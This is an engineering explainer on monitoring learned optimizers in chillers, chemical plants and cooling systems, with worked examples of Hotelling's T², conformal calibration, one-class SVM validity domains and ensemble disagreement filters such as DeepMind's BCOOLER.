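# Detecting out-of-distribution control actions proposed by learned optimizers

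## Why an action within every limit can still be outside the training data

Some chillers, reactors and robots now take their operating targets from a trained model instead of from a human operator or a fixed rule. The model, or a search over the model's predictions, is a learned optimizer. Its output at each time step is a control action: a set of setpoints and on/off commands for the equipment. A setpoint is a target value, such as a chilled-water temperature of 7 °C, that a lower-level controller then works to reach. (Machine-learning researchers also use "learned optimizer" for a network that trains other networks, which is a different subject.)

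Such a model is fitted to records of how the plant ran in the past, and its predictions are only as good as the records near the point being predicted. Data unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD detection means recognising them as they arise. Engineers do this with a monitor, a component separate from the optimizer's objective that scores an input, a proposal or a result and can raise an alarm. Plants commonly also have a cruder safeguard, the limit check, which tests each value separately against its minimum and maximum. A proposal can pass this check on every setting and still be a combination that the plant has never run.

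### From a prediction to a valve

A typical optimizer works in a loop. It reads the plant's state, meaning the current measurements of temperature, flow, load and weather. It then generates candidate actions and feeds each one, with the state, to a trained model that predicts a result such as electricity use over the next hour. It sends the candidate with the best prediction to the plant's ordinary controllers, which adjust valves and motor speeds until the measurements match the setpoints. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the same division in vehicles and robots, where planning components use world models to predict possible futures and pick an action, and low-level controllers execute it. Some learned optimizers have no explicit search. A reinforcement learning policy maps the state straight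 to an action, because the maximising happens earlier, when the policy is trained on rewards.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated the whole control stack of a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. Eight proportional-integral loops, the standard feedback controllers of the process industries, handle routine regulation. A large language model above them proposes operator-level interventions after a fault, such as starting a standby pump. Eleven safety functions work independently of both, and the language model cannot bypass them. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a proposal may be "individually executable but undesirable when applied to the current process state". The safety functions are a poor remedy for such proposals because they protect the plant by stopping it. Without the language model, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop.

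Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) explain in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that a data-driven model is valid only where its training points are dense enough, a region they call the validity domain. Most published optimisation work approximated this region with a box, which sets an independent lower and upper bound on each input. A box is a fair approximation if the data come from simulations on a dense regular grid. Industrial records usually do not fill a box, so hand-picked bounds either exclude good operating points or include regions without data. Hodge and colleagues draw a related distinction between the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which engineers have made a safety case, and the part of that domain that the model has learned. An input can lie inside the design domain and still be OOD for the model.

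### State, action, pair and transition

The label "out of distribution" is incomplete without the object that it describes. A cooling plant gives an example of each.

| What is unlike the training data | Example | When a monitor can score it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Outdoor air hotter than on any day in the records | Before the action |
| Action | Low fan speed with high pump flow, a combination absent from the records at any load | Before the action |
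| State-action pair | One chiller running, common in winter, proposed for a hot afternoon | Before the action |
| Transition (state, action and next state) | A familiar valve opening that yields half the usual flow, because scale has narrowed the pipe | After the action |

A pre-execution check can veto an action because it runs before the action reaches the equipment. A post-execution check needs the plant's response, so it can only warn after the equipment has moved. The optimizer's model can predict the next state in advance, but comparing that prediction with past transitions tests the model rather than the plant's actual response.

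A monitor can easily miss an unfamiliar combination of a familiar state and a familiar action. For example, the training data may include hot afternoons and periods when only one chiller ran, but no hot afternoons with only one chiller running. A monitor that scores the state alone or the action alone would then pass a proposal to run one chiller on a hot afternoon.

Giving a validator the power to veto actions does not always improve results. In a simulated acetone plant with Llama 3.2 3B (a small language model) as the agent, the plant stopped 13 times across 20 scenarios when proposals were not validated. It stopped 7 times when fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure were applied, and 15 times when a language model judged the proposals instead. Vyas and Mercangöz were testing whether an action suits the situation, not how far it lies from the training data.

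### Two proposals that pass the same limit check

Suppose that operators have nearly always raised and lowered two settings together, such as a pump speed and a valve opening, giving them a correlation of 0.9. Each setting is standardised to a historical mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and has limits of ±3. An optimizer might propose (2, 2), with both settings two standard deviations above their means, or (2, −2), with the pump speed two above and the valve opening two below. Both proposals are well within the limits, and both are a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the centre.

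The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Process engineers use its square under the name Hotelling's T², after the statistician Harold Hotelling, who applied the method to bombsight data in 1947:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the proposal, μ is the mean of the historical data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each setting and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised settings with correlation ρ the formula reduces to

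T² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. For (2, 2), the numerator is 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8, so T² is 4.2. For (2, −2), the numerator is 4 + 7.2 + 4 = 15.2, so T² is 80. If the historical settings follow a joint normal distribution, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 99% of those settings have a T² below 9.21. With 9.21 as the threshold, (2, 2) passes and (2, −2) fails, with a T² almost nine times the threshold.

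The data form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal on which the two settings rise together. Their variance is 1.9 along that diagonal and 0.1 across it. Both proposals are at a squared Euclidean distance of 8 from the centre. Dividing that distance by the variance in each proposal's direction gives 8/1.9 = 4.2 for the proposal along the diagonal and 8/0.1 = 80 for the one across it.

Even with two settings, the 99% ellipse has only about 35% of the area of the square that the limits allow, so nearly two-thirds of the permitted combinations would fail the T² test. The proportion that would pass shrinks quickly as the number of settings grows. For ten settings, with every pair correlated at 0.9, the region under the 99% threshold has less than 0.003% of the volume of the box that the limits allow.

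The same calculation applies to state-action pairs. If the first number is the cooling load and the second is the water flow, (2, −2) represents a low flow at a high load. The variables included in x therefore determine what kind of novelty the distance can detect.

The same problem arises without learned models. ISO 7870-7, a standard on multivariate control charts (ISO, 2020), cautions that the usual practice of keeping a separate chart for each characteristic can mislead when the characteristics are highly correlated. With many correlated sensors, however, the inverse of Σ used in T² becomes unstable, so engineers commonly use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. T² then measures distance within those directions, and a second statistic, Q or the squared prediction error, measures the squared length of the part of the deviation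 outside them. If PCA keeps only the diagonal direction in the two-setting example, (2, −2) has a T² of exactly 0 and a Q of 8, against an average Q of 0.1 for normal data. A PCA monitor without Q would pass this proposal, the one that the full T² rejects most strongly.

Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, found something close to this in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since the 1990s. When they cut off one of the plant's feeds, the controllers kept variables near their setpoints. The response curves for reactor pressure and the cooling-water valve stayed inside the 95% bands of normal operation, so testing one variable at a time raised no alarm. Q rose, while T² overlapped heavily with its values in normal runs. They had only ten runs per condition and averaged both statistics over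 each run, which hides variation within a run. A lost feed is also a plant fault rather than an unusual proposed action, though both show up as a broken correlation between variables that each look normal.

An ellipse is a crude outline of the training data. If a plant has a summer mode and a winter mode, the mean of its data lies somewhere between them, and a proposed action at that mean scores zero even if no data lie near it. Convex hulls and one-class classifiers are other ways to draw the boundary.

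### Why the search lands where data are thin

An optimizer picks the permitted action with the highest predicted value, so a proposal like (2, −2) is less a matter of luck than it would be if the optimizer chose at random. Each prediction has some error, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked this out for decision analysis. Suppose three options have the same true value, and the estimate of each carries an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With four options the excess is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that selection never biases the result the other way. Write e for an estimate and v for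 a true value, let A be the option with the highest estimate and let B be the option that is truly best. Then

e(A) − v(A) ≥ e(A) − v(B) ≥ e(B) − v(B)

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than B, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than A's. The estimate of B is unbiased, so e(B) − v(B) averages zero. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

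The bias is largest when the options are equally good, because the errors alone then decide the choice. It persists when the options differ, and is larger than the 2006 paper reported. In their correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) identified an error in their simulation. With three options one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time.

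These figures assume errors of the same size for every option. A plant model has small errors among its training data but can have large ones elsewhere, which makes the search favor actions outside that data. For example, a search might compare 20 candidate actions that would all actually save the same amount of power. Ten lie among the training data, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kW, and ten lie outside it, where the standard deviation is 10 kW. On average, the model overestimates the saving from the best-looking familiar action by 1.5 kW and from the best-looking unfamiliar one by 15 kW, so the search picks an unfamiliar action more than 99% of the time. Even if every unfamiliar action actually saved 5 kW less than the familiar ones, the search would still pick one about 95% of the time.

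The illustration overstates the case by treating errors as independent. A smooth model makes similar errors for neighbouring settings, and Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation to reduce the disappointment. A search over a million nearly identical settings has far fewer than a million independent chances of a lucky error. The search still tends towards regions where the model's errors are large, and some engineers estimate the size of those errors from the spread of predictions across an ensemble of models.

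Reinforcement learning has its own name for the problem when the data are fixed. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call it extrapolation error: a learned value function assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that the data do not contain. The value Q(s, a) (no relation to the residual statistic Q) is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Training moves it towards a target,

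r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, γ is a discount factor just below 1, s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The records contain s′. They may never have contained a′ in combination with s′, and then the second term is an extrapolation. Its error enters the target and spreads back to pairs that the data do cover.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the damage on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained on the same data with the same learning algorithm, but only one had collected the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained only on a million transitions from an expert. It soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because its value function overestimated them, and its value estimates diverged.

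Extrapolation error can make an action's estimated value too high or too low, but maximisation favours the actions whose values are too high. An agent that continues to collect data will try the overrated action, observe the poor result and lower the estimate, though in a plant this means carrying out the poor action on real equipment. An agent limited to fixed records never gets that correction. Giving more weight to the records that resemble the new policy's choices does not help either, since reweighting cannot reconstruct state-action pairs that are absent, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also points out. *Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration* (2020) describes the same risk in power grids, where an agent with a fixed batch of data may wrongly extrapolate some actions to higher values.

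### Setting the threshold

The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more OOD cases. The true-positive rate is the share of OOD cases that trigger the monitor, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

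The threshold of 9.21 depends on the data being normally distributed, and plant data often are not. Conformal calibration replaces this assumption with a ranking. An engineer sets aside 199 normal cases that were not used to fit the monitor, computes their scores and sorts them in ascending order. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 190th score. When a new normal case is ranked with these 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. In general, with n scores and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

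Conformal calibration bounds the false alarm rate for any score, but the rate of missed detections depends entirely on the quality of the score. A random number generator calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate would trigger on 5% of normal cases and detect only 5% of the OOD ones. Even a 5% rate may still be a burden for operators, since at one proposal every five minutes they would have to answer about 14 false alarms a day.

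Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) point out in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* that a conformal false-alarm rate, such as the 5% here, is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. An actual plant has one set, and its false-alarm rate depends on which scores that set happens to contain. With 199 scores and the 190th as the threshold, the rate follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 3.5% or 6.5% would be unremarkable. Contreras and colleagues used conformal calibration for a monitor on a self-driving car's predictions of pedestrian movement, and in one test they calibrated for 4% and got 4.4%.

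All of this requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would leave their joint probability unchanged. Correlation over time can be enough to break this condition, because readings a minute apart are nearly identical and 199 consecutive ones cover just one afternoon. Older control charts have a similar weakness, since traditional techniques assume data that are independent in time (Vanhatalo, 2015). Contreras and colleagues took one random calibration point from each recorded trajectory to keep the points independent. The equivalent in a cooling plant might be one reading a day, so collecting 199 would take more than six months.

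### When the optimizer chooses the new cases

Spacing out the readings does not address how the optimizer chooses actions. If the 199 scores come from operators' past actions, they reflect choices made by training and habit, whereas the optimizer chooses new actions by maximising a model of the same records. The 5% then applies only to actions like the operators', so it can't be used to predict how often the optimizer's proposals will trigger the monitor. An alarm also doesn't establish that a proposal is bad, since some of the savings that justify an optimizer may lie in combinations that operators never tried.

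Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, formalised this situation as feedback covariate shift. Through the model, the training data determine the distribution of the new inputs, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Their main example is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones, but they also list algorithms that use predictive models to take actions that change a system's state. The new input is neither independent of the training inputs nor from the same distribution, so the ranks are no longer equally likely.

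Fannjiang and colleagues weight each score by a likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability density under the new selection procedure divided by its density in the training data. The threshold becomes a weighted quantile that includes the new case. They prove that the resulting confidence sets contain the true outcome at the stated rate for any prediction model and any number of training points.

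In a plant monitor, this weighting can prevent alarms on settings that the optimizer uses much more often than operators did. Suppose operators used a group of settings in 1% of time steps and the optimizer uses it in 20%. The ratio, 20, is the weight given to each score from that group. About two of the 199 calibration scores come from the group, and the other 197 get a weight of about 0.8 each. A new proposal from the group also gets a weight of 20, which is 9% of the total. Only 5% of the weight may lie above the threshold, so the proposal can't trigger an alarm, however extreme its score. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the monitor never raises an alarm on such proposals. If operators never used the settings, computing the ratio would require dividing by zero, a case the theorem excludes by assumption. The weighting in effect redefines "normal" as whatever the optimizer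 tends to choose. That is sensible for putting error bars on a new protein, but it defeats the purpose of a monitor meant to detect departures from the records.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, that conformal prediction extends in principle to any joint distribution of the data. They describe the most general version as "exceedingly impractical to compute", but they also derived workable algorithms for several shifts that a learning agent causes by its own choices.

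A different approach is to restrain the optimizer until the old data are informative about it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy, such as the one that produced the records, and an optimized policy that nobody has tried. They cap the likelihood ratio between the two at β. With β near zero, the combined policy behaves like the safe one, and with a large β it behaves like the optimized one. Their method moves from cautious values of β towards aggressive ones and stops while every value so far, with a conservative adjustment, still meets the user's risk tolerance. Estimating the risk at every β and taking the most aggressive value that looks safe would repeat the optimizer's curse, because selection favours the candidates whose risk the data understate. Once β is chosen, the agent draws proposals and randomly discards some of them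 so that the cap holds.

The tests covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not physical plants. The method also needs a policy that assigns an explicit probability to every action. A plant optimizer that searches a model and returns the single best setting does not provide these probabilities, so an engineer would have to make its choices random before the method could cap the probability ratio.

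## A sulfur recovery unit: learning the region in which a model is valid

A more direct way to restrain an optimizer is to learn where the training data lie and confine the search to that region. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this with records from a sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. It is the journal version of their 2020 paper. Refineries use such units to remove sulfur from waste gas. A furnace burns part of the incoming gas, which is rich in hydrogen sulfide, and two catalytic reactors treat the product. The reactors work best when the gas contains two molecules of hydrogen sulfide for each molecule of sulfur dioxide, and the plant approaches that ratio by adjusting a secondary flow of air.

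Two neural networks, trained on about 9,000 samples, predict the two concentrations in the outgoing gas. Their input is 20 numbers, which are the values of five gas and air flows at the current time step and at three earlier ones. The optimizer can choose only one of these, the current secondary air flow, and the other 19 are measurements. A monitor that scores all 20 numbers together therefore scores a state-action pair, with some recent history included in the state.

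*A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) compares 12 machine-learning models of a methyl acetate process. Ensembles of decision trees predicted noticeably worse at operating conditions outside their training domain, an example of the errors that such a monitor guards against.

### Bounds, hull and classifier

The simplest description of the region is a box, which bounds each input separately. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, show a box failing on real data. They trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wines from chemical measurements, then searched for the measurements with the highest predicted score. In the data, acidity and pH move in opposite directions, as chemistry requires. When the search was limited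 only by the box, it returned measurements that violated this relationship.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training point. In two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around the data. A point lies inside if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull fits correlated data much better than a box does, but it also includes everything between the points, such as untried blends of a plant's summer and winter modes. A single stray reading can also enlarge it.

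A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can draw a boundary with holes and separate pieces. It is a classifier that learns from normal examples alone, which suits plants because few have records of invalid operation. Its decision function is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) − ρ

and it accepts x if f(x) is at least 0. The exponential measures how similar x is to the training point xᵢ. It equals 1 when the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if γ is large. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, so the sum is an average similarity to the training data, and ρ is the threshold it must reach. Training sets most of the weights to zero. The points that keep a positive weight, called support vectors, lie on the boundary or outside it.

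The engineer also chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1 that caps each weight at 1/(νN), where N is the number of training points. Since the weights add up to 1, at least νN points must have nonzero weight. Every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most νN points can lie outside. With 9,000 points and ν = 0.03, the classifier would have at least 270 support vectors and could leave up to 270 points outside. The boundary can therefore exclude stray readings that would stretch a hull. The limit on excluded points applies only to the training set, so an engineer who wants a specified false-alarm rate on new data still has to calibrate the threshold.

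### Eight points on a circle

Suppose the training data are eight points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The centre of the circle is at a distance of 1 from every training point, but it lies within the separate bounds, which run from −1 to 1 on both axes. Because it is the average of the eight points, it also lies inside the hull and has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the best possible score.

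By symmetry, the SVM gives each point a weight of 1/8 and places all eight exactly on its boundary. The threshold ρ is therefore the average similarity at any one of them. Whether the classifier notices the hole depends on γ:

| γ | Threshold ρ | Centre of the circle | Halfway between two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.827 | 0.905, accepted | 0.838, accepted |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.135, rejected | 0.213, accepted |
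| 4 | 0.149 | 0.018, rejected | 0.142, rejected |

With γ = 0.1, similarity falls so slowly with distance that a point moderately close to all eight training points scores higher than a point at one of them and far from the others. The centre therefore scores higher than the training points themselves. As γ increases, the classifier starts rejecting the centre at about 1.36. At γ = 2, it accepts a connected ring around the rejected centre. At γ = 4, it still rejects the centre but splits the ring into eight separate regions, one around each training point.

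Schweidtmann and colleagues reverse these effects in their prose, where they associate overfitting with a small γ. Their formula implies the opposite, as does their tuning recipe, which lowers γ until the number of support vectors no longer falls much.

### Looking for holes before choosing

An engineer can see a hole in a plot of two inputs but not in data with 20, so Schweidtmann and colleagues look for holes with persistent homology, a method from topology. It links every pair of training points within a distance ε of each other, fills in every triangle whose three sides are all links, and does the equivalent in higher dimensions. As ε grows, separate clusters merge, and rings of points form and later fill in. The method records the ε at which each cluster or hole appears and disappears. Features that persist over a wide range of ε reflect the shape of the data, while short-lived ones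 are usually noise.

On the eight-point circle, no points are linked until ε reaches 0.765, the distance between neighbours. The points then form a ring around an empty centre. This hole remains until ε reaches 1.85, when triangles first cover the centre. A hole that persists over such a wide range of ε is a reason to use the SVM. If the method finds neither holes nor separate clusters, Schweidtmann and colleagues use the convex hull, which adds only linear constraints to the search.

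They tested both descriptions on eight artificial data sets with two inputs each. On each set they trained a small neural network to imitate a known function, then had a solver find the network's lowest prediction, once inside the hull and once inside the SVM's boundary. Since they knew the function, they could measure the network's error at each point the solver chose.

| Data set | Hole or clusters found | Error at optimum, hull | Error at optimum, SVM |
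|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Neither | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | Clusters | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | Neither | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with hole | Hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with hole | Hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Clusters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | Neither | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the banana-shaped data, the hull includes the empty space inside the curve. The solver chose a point there because the network predicted a value of −5.2, lower than the −4.3 the solver found inside the SVM's boundary. The true value at that point was about +3.3.

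These results support the SVM much better than the rule for choosing it. Persistent homology detects holes and clusters but cannot reliably tell a convex outline from a dented one, as Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge. The rule would therefore select the hull for the banana, where the error was largest. It would also select the hull for the box, where noisy points stretched the hull and the solver went into the added region. Skipping the topology and always using the SVM would have increased the error by at most 0.01 on any of the eight sets and greatly reduced it on several. The hull's advantage is speed, but with the faster formulation described below, the SVM problems took only 0.19 to 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the hull.

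The SVM also did better than the hull in a larger comparison by Shi and colleagues. They ran 210 searches over models of seven known functions, with six kinds of constraint to keep the search near the data. On average, the hull closed 44% of the gap between the unconstrained result and the true optimum, and the SVM closed 62%. A limit on the Mahalanobis distance closed 46%, a limit on the distance to the nearest training point 58%, and a constraint based on PCA 21%. An isolation forest did best, at 73%. It splits the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits separate it from the rest.

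The ranking partly reflects the design of the test. Shi and colleagues drew the training data from normal distributions centred on the true optimum, which favours any constraint that keeps the search close to the middle of the data. The ranking could differ for a plant whose best settings lie at the edge of its records.

### The air flow that the solver chose

Exact persistent homology required too much computation for the 20-dimensional sulfur data, so Schweidtmann and colleagues used an approximation. The approximation showed several long-lived holes and a separate cluster, and they trained a one-class SVM. They then took a random operating point from the plant's records and used the solver to choose the current secondary air flow.

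It chose 0.266 on a scaled range, compared with values between 0.174 and 0.198 at the three earlier time steps in the same input. The networks predicted an imbalance between the two gases of 0.000013. The lowest possible imbalance is zero, so satisfying the SVM constraint barely worsened predicted performance.

We don't know whether the SVM prevented a mistake. Schweidtmann and colleagues solved the sulfur problem only with the SVM constraint, so we can't compare the result with the optimum under separate bounds or the hull. They also had no physical model of the plant, so they could not check whether an air flow of 0.266 would have produced the predicted gas. The test was also easy because the operating point came from the records, so the 19 measured inputs were already familiar. In a state far from the records, the SVM might not accept any air flow, and the plant would then need a fallback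 controller.

The solver took 0.33 seconds, fast enough for many plants. It is a global solver, which repeatedly splits the ranges of the variables and discards the parts that cannot contain the optimum. A common way to write the SVM constraint adds two variables for every support vector, one for its distance from the candidate and one for the resulting similarity, and the solver may then have to split their ranges too. Schweidtmann and colleagues instead substitute the expressions for these variables into the formula, which leaves only the settings as variables.

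Their claim that the short formulation is over 3,000 times faster comes from one of the two-dimensional tests, where their own solver, MAiNGO, took 0.31 seconds with the short formulation and had not finished after 1,000 seconds with the long one. Across the eight tests, MAiNGO was at least 583 times faster with the short formulation, but the recorded gains with the commercial solver BARON were only 5- to 22-fold.

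### Veto or constraint

An engineer can also apply the classifier only after the search, to the finished proposal. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes such a check for searches over arrangements of atoms. If a proposed arrangement is too far from the nearest training point, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the trusted region and runs the computationally demanding exact calculation there. A plant without a good simulator has no equivalent calculation to run, because the only way to learn the true result is to carry out the action. If the classifier rejects a proposal, the plant has to keep its current settings or switch to a simpler controller.

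Building the classifier into the search avoids most of these dead ends, because the solver then returns an action that already passes, if one exists. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, where they optimized the wings of small gliders together with their flight controls. A neural network predicted the aerodynamic forces and gave a confidence score. The search could use only wing shapes for which this score stayed above a minimum in the flight conditions that the planned manoeuvres would reach. Without this constraint, the search moved to wing shapes for which the network was unreliable.

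The drawback is that the search then also selects for the classifier's mistakes. If the predicted result keeps improving towards the edge of the permitted region, the optimum lies on that edge. Shi and colleagues note that solutions of such problems commonly fall at the extremes of what the constraints allow. Where the classifier's boundary is too far out, the search has more room to find an action whose predicted result is better than its actual result.

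To see how much this can matter, suppose a search compares 1,000 actions that would all save the same amount of power. Of these, 900 lie among the training data and 100 lie outside it. As in the earlier example, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kW for the actions among the data and 10 kW for those outside. A monitor accepts all the actions among the data and mistakenly accepts 5% of those outside.

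- As a veto on the finished proposal, the monitor works well. The search almost always proposes an unfamiliar action, and the monitor stops it 95% of the time.
- As a constraint, the same monitor removes 95 of the 100 unfamiliar actions before the search chooses. The best-looking of the remaining five still beats all 900 familiar ones about 90% of the time.

So an unfamiliar action gets through 5% of the time in one arrangement and 90% in the other, because the second gives the optimizer more than one try. Software that responds to each veto by requesting the next-best proposal ends up with the same action that the constrained search would have chosen, even though the monitor is nominally a separate check.

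The calculation assumes independent errors and randomly scattered misses, which makes it pessimistic for a well-tuned SVM. Such a classifier's misses tend to lie just beyond its boundary, where the data are still close and the model's errors are modest. In the eight two-dimensional tests, the error at the SVM-constrained optimum never exceeded 0.70. Misses are more serious when a classifier accepts a region deep inside a gap, as the SVM with γ = 0.1 does on the eight-point circle.

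### Evidence from learned constraints

Research on learned constraints gives further evidence of this selection. A learned constraint predicts whether an action will meet a physical requirement, such as a minimum product flow, rather than whether it resembles the training data. But the optimizer uses it in the same way as a validity classifier and can exploit its errors just as easily.

*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) combines the two ideas. At each step, the method fits a simple model of the unknown constraint to nearby data and searches only within the convex hull of those data. In the paper's worked example, a point is allowed if the true constraint is 0 or less. Its values at the first three steps were 0.141, 0.032 and 0.020, so each step slightly violated the true constraint despite staying inside its hull and satisfying the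 learned one. Three steps in one example are weak evidence, but selection would produce errors in this direction.

In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on a simulated membrane reactor that makes hydrogen. The optimizer chose flows, temperature and reactor dimensions to minimise cost while keeping the product flow at 50 or more. They solved 100 versions of the problem with different costs and checked each solution against the reactor's equations. With a single learned model as the constraint, the share of solutions that actually met the flow requirement was below the 90% target for every type of model they tried. Requiring most models in an ensemble to agree that a solution met the requirement brought the share close to the target only when the models were neural networks.

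Ovalle and colleagues add a safety margin. A second network estimates the size of the first one's error at each point, and conformal calibration on 200 held-out samples scales that estimate. The optimizer may then choose an action only if the whole interval around the prediction meets the requirement. This version reached the 90% target with every type of model, and the margin worsened the objective value by about 7% on average. This is good evidence that a constraint inside the search can remain reliable under the optimizer's selection of actions if the margin is large enough. However, the data were sampled from across the permitted inputs, so the test provides little evidence about a plant whose records leave large parts of that range empty.

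Their guarantee also assumes that, among actions that truly meet the requirement, passing the constraint does not change the chance that the interval contains the true value. They found that this held approximately in their experiments, but concede that it could fail if the permitted region is biased towards places where the intervals are wrong. They call the assumption an "unavoidable theoretical compromise", because the calibration data help to define the region from which the optimizer chooses.

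Once a classifier is part of the search, every result the solver returns has already satisfied it, so checking the result with the same classifier adds no information. An engineer who also wants a veto needs a second monitor that the search cannot query, and the two may still miss the same errors if they learned from the same records.

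## Cooling plants: rejecting actions on which an ensemble of models disagrees

Since 2018, Google's data centres have combined a filter inside the optimizer's search with separate checks outside it. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned optimizer that recommended cooling settings, which human operators reviewed and carried out. In 2018 they let the system control the cooling equipment directly and added safeguards, which Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

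Every five minutes, the system feeds readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks, which predict energy use and temperatures for different combinations of settings. The system estimates its confidence in each of the billions of possible actions and drops those with low confidence. It also checks actions against the operators' list of safety constraints, and the data centre's control system checks the chosen action against its own list before changing any equipment. If the optimizer still violates a constraint, the plant moves automatically to a neutral state. Operators can return to the older rule-based controls at any time.

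Only the confidence estimate can detect an OOD action, because the two constraint checks test only for forbidden settings. Google also restricted the optimizer to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. A narrower range contains fewer untried combinations of settings but does not exclude them all.

Savings against the historical baseline rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not explain how the system calculated its confidence or how many actions it rejected for low confidence. DeepMind and Google later built a controller for commercial buildings that uses a similar core algorithm, and its designers published the details.

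### BCOOLER: ten models and 100,000 candidates

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe this controller, BCOOLER, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and proposes 12 values, including chilled-water temperatures, the flow of condenser water and the number of pumps to run.

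BCOOLER's predictions come from an ensemble of ten neural networks. Each network takes the 50 measurements and 12 proposed values as input and makes 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Each of the others is the highest or lowest reading, over the same period, of a sensor whose readings have to stay within a limit. The ten networks have the same structure and train on the same data, but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. The ensemble's disagreement about a quantity, or the spread, is the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions of it.

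The networks learn to predict outcomes that the plant actually recorded. Their training targets therefore contain no estimated value for an action that nobody took, which is the term that causes extrapolation error in the value functions Fujimoto and colleagues studied. In BCOOLER, extrapolation begins when the search asks the trained networks about new actions. The algorithm then works as follows:

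1. It generates combinations of settings, most of them close to the previous action and a few further away. It discards any that break one of 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which leaves about 100,000 candidates.
2. It gives each candidate, together with the current measurements, to the ten networks. For energy use and for each of the 24 sensors, it calculates the mean prediction μ and the spread σ.
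3. It removes a candidate unless μ + ασ ≤ u for every sensor with an upper limit u. The number α sets how heavily disagreement counts.
4. In 95% of time steps it exploits, choosing the candidate with the highest value of −μ − ασ for energy. Disagreement counts against a candidate here.
5. In the other 5% it explores, choosing at random but favouring candidates with a high value of −μ + ασ. Disagreement now counts in a candidate's favour.

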